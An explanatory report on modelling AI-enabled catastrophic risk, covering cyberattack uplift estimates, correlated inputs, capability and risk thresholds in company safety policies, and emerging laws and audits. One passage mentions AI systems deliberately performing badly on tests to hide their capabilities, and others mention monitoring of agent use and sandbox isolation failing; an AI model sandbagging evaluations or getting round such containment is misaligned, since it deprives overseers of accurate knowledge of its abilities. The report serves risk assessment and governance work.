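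Old data are also a problem because crime changes for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the ransomware gang Cl0p used to lock victims' files as well as steal their data, but it increasingly just steals data. So an analyst has to choose between older records that are out of date and newer ones that already include the effects of AI.

Either choice can hide part of the uplift. Suppose that attackers with AI succeed 3% of the time today, and that attackers without it would succeed 1.5% of the time. Three years ago, before companies improved their defences, the rate without AI was 2%. Last year, half of the attackers already used AI. (All these numbers are invented.)

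| Baseline | Success rate | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Records from three years ago | 2% | 1.5 times the baseline |
| Records from last year | 2.25% | 1.3 times the baseline |
| Attackers without AI today | 1.5% | 2 times the baseline |

Only the last row gives the right answer, but there will soon be no records for it. Jackson and colleagues expect that the only way to measure uplift may eventually be to recruit volunteers and give AI to some of them. That would provide a clean comparison for tasks that volunteers can safely attempt, but it wouldn't measure how many more people become criminals because AI has made crime easier.

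### Five steps in two worlds

Even with accurate data for every step, a model can give a badly wrong total if it ignores how the steps are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on the power grid has five steps, all of which must succeed. Nobody knows whether AI's skill at hacking exercises carries over to real networks. If it does, AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 10% of the time. The two possibilities are equally likely.

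The average chance of success at each step is 50%. Multiplying five of these averages gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.1%

But no world exists in which the chance at each step is 50%. The whole attack succeeds 59% of the time in the first world (0.9^5) and 0.001% of the time in the second (0.1^5). The true average is

(59.049% + 0.001%) ÷ 2 = 29.5%

The simple multiplication is therefore more than nine times too low, although every number that went into it was correct.

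One solution, which SaferAI uses, is to ask experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. Here the right answers would be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to 29.5%. They rise because each success makes it more likely that we are in the world where AI is good at this. An expert who forgets what the earlier successes imply will still answer 50% for each step.

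Correlation can also lower the total. If the attackers had two alternative routes into a network, with the same 90% and 10% chances, treating the routes as independent would give a 75% chance that at least one works. The true average is 59%, because the second route tends to fail when the first does.

The number of attackers may also depend on the chance of success, since easy crimes attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't include this link. If there were a 50% chance of 20 attackers who each succeed 2% of the time and a 50% chance of 60 who each succeed 6% of the time, and each attacker made one attempt, the average would be 2 successful attacks. Multiplying the average number of attackers (40) by the average success rate (4%) gives only 1.6.

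Adding all the correlations to a model requires a separate estimate for each pair of inputs, usually without any data. Five inputs have 10 possible pairs, and ten inputs have 45 (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Jackson and colleagues warn that these estimates can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including the correlations.

It takes less work to add one shared cause that affects many inputs, such as whether skill at exercises carries over to real networks. SaferAI's benchmark scores already work partly in this way, because a higher score generally raises the estimates at every step. Murray and colleagues identify another shared cause, which they haven't yet modelled: tests may fail to reveal what an AI system can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly. That would make the estimates in every scenario too low. They expect this to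 outweigh any other input, so a modeller who can add only one correlation should probably add this one.

### Missing scenarios and moving defenders

A model that adds up the harm from different scenarios counts no harm from those it leaves out, which is why the workshop's participants thought that partial models might give only a lower bound. For example, if a set of scenarios adds up to $2 billion a year and covers 40% of the harm, the full total is $5 billion a year. But nobody knows the real percentage, and there is no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

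The gap exists partly because SaferAI found that it had to define its scenarios narrowly to get credible estimates, so it gave up breadth for depth. It also preferred attacks that were common in the past, which leaves out new kinds, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars on its own initiative. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high.

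Models that describe a single moment can overestimate risk because they leave out how defenders adapt. Murray and colleagues omitted new defences on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That assumption is reasonable for the first few months but becomes less so over time. Suppose a new AI system raises an attack's success rate from 2% to 4% in January, and companies bring it down to 2.5% in July. The average for the year is 3.25%, so a model that keeps the rate at 4% overestimates it by 23%. If the rate then stays at 2.5%, the three-year average is 2.75%, and the same model overestimates it by 45%.

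Attackers adapt too, sometimes during a single attack that lasts for weeks. Models that include these reactions need many estimates, so the alternative is to keep the models simple and revise them often. Participants generally thought the models should be revised after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system, a new type of attack or evidence against one of a model's main assumptions. This requires someone to keep a list of the assumptions and watch for evidence against them, and participants worried that the field doesn't have the resources to keep up.

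### How detail can mislead

Participants at the workshop doubted that the available data justify much complexity in a model, and thought that added detail could give "a false sense of accuracy".

A simulation can understate the uncertainty in a risk estimate if it treats errors in the inputs as independent when they share a cause. Suppose a model multiplies ten inputs, each of which could be twice or half what the modeller thinks. Independent errors will partly cancel out, and the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine, but if the errors share a cause and all point the same way, it will be wrong by a factor of 1,024.

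Murray and colleagues note that when they ask experts about a small part of an attack, each expert may imagine a different way of carrying it out. One might picture a stolen password and another a software flaw. Combining their answers can produce an attack that nobody had in mind and that might not be possible. A broader question, such as whether a government's hackers would get into the network at all, avoids this problem because the experts can draw on everything they know about such attacks. SaferAI therefore tries to stop dividing a step when dividing it further would add more error than it removes. This rule is sensible, but applying it takes judgement, and two teams could easily stop at different points.

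### Testing without a catastrophe

Researchers can't check models of AI catastrophes against records of past ones, the way insurers check models of flood damage against records of floods. The models are meant to assess the risk before a catastrophe happens, so researchers have proposed several partial substitutes for this check.

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In the earlier extortion example, the expected damage with AI was $115.2 million a year. If the number of attackers could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 90, the result ranges from $38 million to $346 million. If the damage per attack could be $10 million to $14 million, the result ranges only from $96 million to $134 million, so it makes sense to estimate the number of attackers more precisely first. In real models, the most important input may be less clear. Murray and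 colleagues found that all four factors in their nine models contributed similarly to the uncertainty, and that settling any one of them would leave much of it.

A stable result would be reassuring only about the inputs in the model. The fault tree that left out bribery could pass a sensitivity analysis, because changing its inputs would not reveal the missing route.

Researchers can also test parts of a model. SaferAI would like to publish predictions before other researchers run experiments on how much AI helps people with hacking tasks, and then compare them with the results. These experiments are probably the cleanest available check, because the researchers control who has AI. But a model can be right about each part and still be wrong about the total. In the example with two worlds, an experimenter who measured each step separately would confirm the average of 50% and could still calculate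 a total of 3.1%.

SaferAI also tested its review process by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check. It had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks, but one expert and three errors are not much evidence. A reviewer who notices only 70% of such errors would still catch all three about a third of the time. The trial is also a poor test for errors that the reviewer shares with the modellers.

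Modellers can also build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Weather forecasters do this, giving more weight to the models that have predicted best. AI risk modellers have no record of past predictions from which to set weights, but the comparison could still help with decisions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safety measure is best. For example, one model might estimate that spare equipment would save an electricity company $50 million a year and email filters $20 million, while another estimates $500 million and $200 million. If the two measures cost the same, the company can choose the equipment without knowing which model is right. The agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same benchmarks, old crime data and experts, since they may share mistakes.

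The most demanding test is to score predictions about smaller events. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, ransomware groups will carry out substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and also steal data. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, something in the model is probably wrong.

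Even this test could be hard to interpret. AI systems and crime are both changing quickly, so it is difficult to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI capability. Criminals also change tactics for reasons other than AI. If other gangs follow Cl0p and stop locking files, double extortion could decline while AI makes data theft much more common. Anyone who registers such a prediction should therefore specify which attacks count and which AI systems criminals can use, including those anyone can download.

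A model's accuracy on small events is also weak evidence of its accuracy on the largest ones. Suppose two models both correctly predict the yearly number of ordinary ransomware attacks, but one puts the chance of a trillion-dollar attack at 1% a year and the other at 0.01%. The chance of ten years without such an attack is about 90% under the first model and 99.9% under the second, so observing none in that time would hardly help to choose between them. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

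### Should researchers publish uncertain numbers?

Murray and colleagues argue that risk models should use numerical estimates, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. A critic who thinks there are 50 ransomware groups instead of 10 can change that number and recalculate. Numerical predictions can also be checked against later data. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and several years of consistent records show no change, the modelers have to explain why. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Verbal ratings such as Anthropic's are also hard to refute, because no event short of a catastrophe could show whether "very low" or "low" was right.

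The case against publishing estimates is that people remember the number and forget the uncertainty. A newspaper can report SaferAI's most likely figure for ransomware against small companies and leave out the very wide range around it. A company that wants to release a product can quote the low end. Published estimates may also influence the experts who check them. Murray and colleagues worry that their reviewers stayed too close to the finished baseline they were given, and a well-known figure could have the same effect on a whole field. Later estimates would then seem to confirm that figure without being independent of it.

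Publishing some details could also help attackers. Many participants at the workshop wanted modellers to share their general findings widely, but to share sensitive scenarios and numbers only with trusted technical bodies. This is reasonable for a model that identifies the weakest step in the defence of a power grid. But it weakens the main argument for publishing, because outsiders can't dispute withheld inputs. Independent reviewers would need full access to check those inputs on their behalf.

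The case for publishing seems stronger, as long as the total is published with its inputs, range and omissions. For the invented power cut, "1% a year" on its own would be easy to misuse. A better report would give a range of 0.1% to 5% and state that the estimate excludes bribery and assumes the repair crews' phones still work. An engineer who knows that the phones run on the same network as the substations could then correct that assumption.

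## Can the results decide whether an AI system is released?

A risk estimate can settle a release decision only if someone has said in advance how much risk is too much. If an AI model would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a two-day power cut, the developer still needs a limit to compare that figure with. Most AI companies have no such limit and instead set limits on what a model can do, which is easier to test.

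### Limits on ability and limits on harm

A capability threshold for the power cut might be that the model can break into a realistic copy of an electricity company's network without human help. A risk threshold might be that releasing the model must not raise the yearly chance of a power cut by more than 0.1 percentage points. (Both are invented.)

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that older industries often use risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

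Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle. A risk threshold is defined in terms of what people care about, and a company that sets one before testing can't easily decide afterwards that the result is acceptable. But AI risk estimates are very unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

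Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept an increase in risk of at most 0.1 percentage points. Using its risk model, it estimates that an AI system that solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises would add 0.05 points, and one that solves 80% would add 0.4. The company sets its capability threshold at 65%, and any system that scores higher needs stronger safeguards before release.

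This keeps an unreliable risk calculation out of the launch meeting, where commercial pressure is greatest, but the threshold still depends on that calculation. If the risk model is wrong by a factor of ten, 65% is the wrong threshold, and the precision of the test score will hide the error.

A company that uses a risk threshold also has to say which part of an estimate's range it will compare with the threshold. For example, SaferAI's estimate for ransomware against small companies was most likely $103 million a year, with a high end of $1.7 billion. If the limit were $1 billion, the most likely figure would be under it but the high end would be over.

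### What the companies have promised

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards. They could base these thresholds on estimates of risk, model capabilities or other measures, and have mostly used capabilities. The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the Google DeepMind and OpenAI wording collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

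| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
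| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; or replacing the scarce experts needed for new weapons | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the laboratory work without human help |
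| AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost; or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Progress accelerates substantially | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Anthropic also has a threshold for systems that could sabotage important work if they were misaligned. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2. Google DeepMind extended its framework (2025) in April 2026 with version 3.1, which added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Google's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it mentions expected harm, but a reader can't apply it without knowing how much harm counts as "severe".

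The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model with High capability before releasing it. If a model has Critical capability, the company must also do this during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so commits the company to little.

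The framework affected OpenAI's work on its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. A capability threshold of this kind sets conditions for a release but doesn't forbid one, and OpenAI has since released versions of Astra.

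Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. In April 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" teams such as those with expert support. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic as conceding that, read literally, "many models already" did, and that the wording didn't match the risk it had in mind. By July, the threshold was whether a model could replace one of the few specialists that such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is clearer and probably closer to the real danger, but outsiders can't tell whether it also allows more risk, because neither version specifies an amount of risk. A risk threshold set beforehand would have let them check.

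Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much room for judgement remains. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of November 10 in which Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but they may have different consequences. The policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the report's public version omits important information, so a declaration about future models may not be enough to require one.

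OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different kind of limit, based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a certain milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

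### From company wording to dollars

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) is an attempt to put the companies' differently worded thresholds on a common scale. For cyberattacks, the scale measures the expected harm a model adds per year.

The calculation starts from GovAI's estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so a threshold based on official complaints would miss most of the harm. The team divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For the theft of login details, for example, it assumes 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which makes $80 billion. It then assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would lead to 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed:

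16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model over the internet. The team applies a multiplier to this figure for other kinds of release.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
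| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for the most capable states, whose agents can pose as legitimate customers.

The team compares these results with a reference level of $1 billion a year. The estimated harm from public access is above that level even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion, while the estimate for vetted customers stays below it even if cybercrime costs $1 trillion. To bring the estimated harm from a public release below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an open service gives them.

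Most of the inputs are the team's own assumptions, as it acknowledges. The $500 billion comes from outside research, and the team used results from a simulated network to help estimate the success rates for some of the more skilled attacks. But it chose its breakdown into ten kinds of attack to add up to that total, and it has no source for the multipliers. It also estimated the number of extra attempts itself and did not account for harm prevented by AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from the simpler crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, still far above the reference.

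Some of the omissions make the total too low. The calculation includes only additional attempts, but existing criminals would use the model too. If their success rate at stealing login details rose from 10% to 12%, that would add $16 billion to the total.

The $1 billion reference is a more serious problem. The team took it from SB 53, where it applies to a single incident, and applied it to a year's total made up mostly of small frauds. By this calculation, even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion a year. A dangerous hacking model and a fairly ordinary one both exceed the reference many times over, so it can't distinguish between them.

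Under the proposed cyber threshold, a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network at all, within a fixed computing budget and regardless of the dollar figures. No model had done so before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so this part of its policy didn't oblige it to take precautions with Mythos Preview, though it still could. A common threshold would have treated the two models alike.

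To avoid relying on one lucky run, the team requires the lower end of a statistical range for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method it chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, puts it at about 0.3%. Chance can also hide an ability, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Requiring a set number of successes in a larger number of runs would work better.

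The paper also proposes higher thresholds, for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets without human help. These matter more now that models have passed the lowest one, but the paper defines them less precisely.

### Where the dollar method stops

For biological weapons, the team found the evidence too limited to support a number. The companies already define their lower thresholds in much the same way, as help for people with modest training to make known weapons. To measure this, the team looked for a test that the best models have not yet mastered, that several organisations have validated, and that covers every stage of an attack, but no test met all three conditions.

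Anthropic's trials with human participants came closest. Help from Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores 1.82-fold, and help from Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just short of the twofold mark Anthropic had set beforehand. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance.

The lack of past attacks also makes the risk from engineered viruses hard to estimate. Righetti gave numbers anyway, with very wide ranges. These are useful to a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines, but it would be hard to hold a company to a limit when the estimate can vary a hundredfold. The calculation for cyberattacks also consists largely of assumptions. Its main advantages over the virus estimates are an outside estimate of the total and a test of a whole attack.

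For AI research, the team abandoned harm as its measure and used the speed of progress instead. Its threshold is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That would add 12 extra months of progress, the same as a year at double speed, which is roughly the threshold in Anthropic's rule. For Mythos Preview, the rate was about 2.7 times the earlier one, below the common threshold. But if progress continued at that rate for a year, it could meet Anthropic's rule without reaching the common threshold, which is bound to be undemanding because it is a minimum that all three companies could accept.

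### What the law requires

The European code of practice calls for signatories to model risks to society using "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define the term. SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds and assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that California penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard. A company with a vague framework is therefore less likely to be penalised than one with a precise framework.

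New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like the Californian and European rules, the act doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe or require a particular method, such as fault trees or expert panels. This flexibility makes sense while researchers disagree about methods, but it means two developers can comply fully and still produce results that can't be compared. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices, which are still based on its Preparedness Framework, meet the Californian and European rules.

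An Illinois law of July 2026 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards exist.

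An audit can only be as strict as the standard it applies. An auditor who checks a developer against the developer's own framework can confirm that it ran the promised tests, but can't judge whether the threshold was sensible. Anthropic's policy already provides for a review of this kind about once a year, which covers procedure and not outcomes.

### Why other industries also use fixed requirements

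Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with fixed ("deterministic") requirements, which must hold whatever the estimates are. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a requirement that no single failure may cause loss of life.

Estimates and fixed requirements make up for each other's weaknesses. The fault tree for the power cut left out bribery, so its estimate was too low. A fixed requirement that no single person can open the switches at every substation would limit the damage a bribed technician could do, even if no analyst had thought of bribery. But the company would still need estimates to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on repair crews or on network security.

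Showing that a system meets a very low risk limit also requires knowledge of its design. An aircraft maker would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure happens less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can instead combine failure rates for known parts with rules such as having a backup for each critical system.

Developers of current AI models can do much less of this because they have no such design to work from. Suppose a company wants to guarantee that its model never explains how to make a dangerous virus. If the model refuses all 3,000 randomly chosen requests in a test, the company can be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than one such request in 1,000. That falls short of a guarantee, and people trying to get round the safeguards don't send random requests. Touzet and colleagues therefore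 call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

In the meantime, regulators could set fixed requirements for the safeguards around a model. OpenAI's measures for Astra, for example, included isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. Inspectors can check such measures far more easily than they can predict how a model will behave, although the break-in at Hugging Face showed that isolation can fail.

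### Who should model, check and decide?

Developers are well placed to build the risk models because they have the test results, the transcripts and access to the AI system, but they also lose money when a release is late. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to model the risks, have independent experts audit the risk models, and compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying a release. A looser alternative is a safety case, in which the developer argues that its system is safe and chooses much of the evidence. Touzet and colleagues think safety cases should draw on risk models but can't replace them, because safety cases don't aim to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity.

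Anthropic's own experts write the risk report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The report has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticism. But Anthropic selects them, with the approval of a trust that also elects most of the company's board, and the company doesn't have to follow their judgement. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs.

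Anthropic's policy says the best system would probably have third parties decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators could see the failed tests and discarded estimates that a finished report leaves out. They might also come to depend on the company's goodwill, so it matters who pays them and who can dismiss them.

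Better modelling can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues list three choices behind any risk limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit, though they want companies to start experimenting now. Touzet and colleagues likewise leave the choice to policymakers. This seems right, because most of the people who would die in a power cut never agreed to the risk and may gain little from the model. But regulators often lack the technical staff to question a developer's estimate, and developers can easily satisfy a limit on paper if regulators can't check it.

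A limit for each company would not be enough either. If ten developers each added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, all ten could meet the hypothetical limit from the start of this section, yet together they would add about a full point. Competition makes this harder to fix. Anthropic's policy allows it to argue that its own models add little to the danger from its rivals' models, although its board and the trust must then approve the risk report. Each developer could make the same argument, so someone outside the companies has to set a limit on the total risk.
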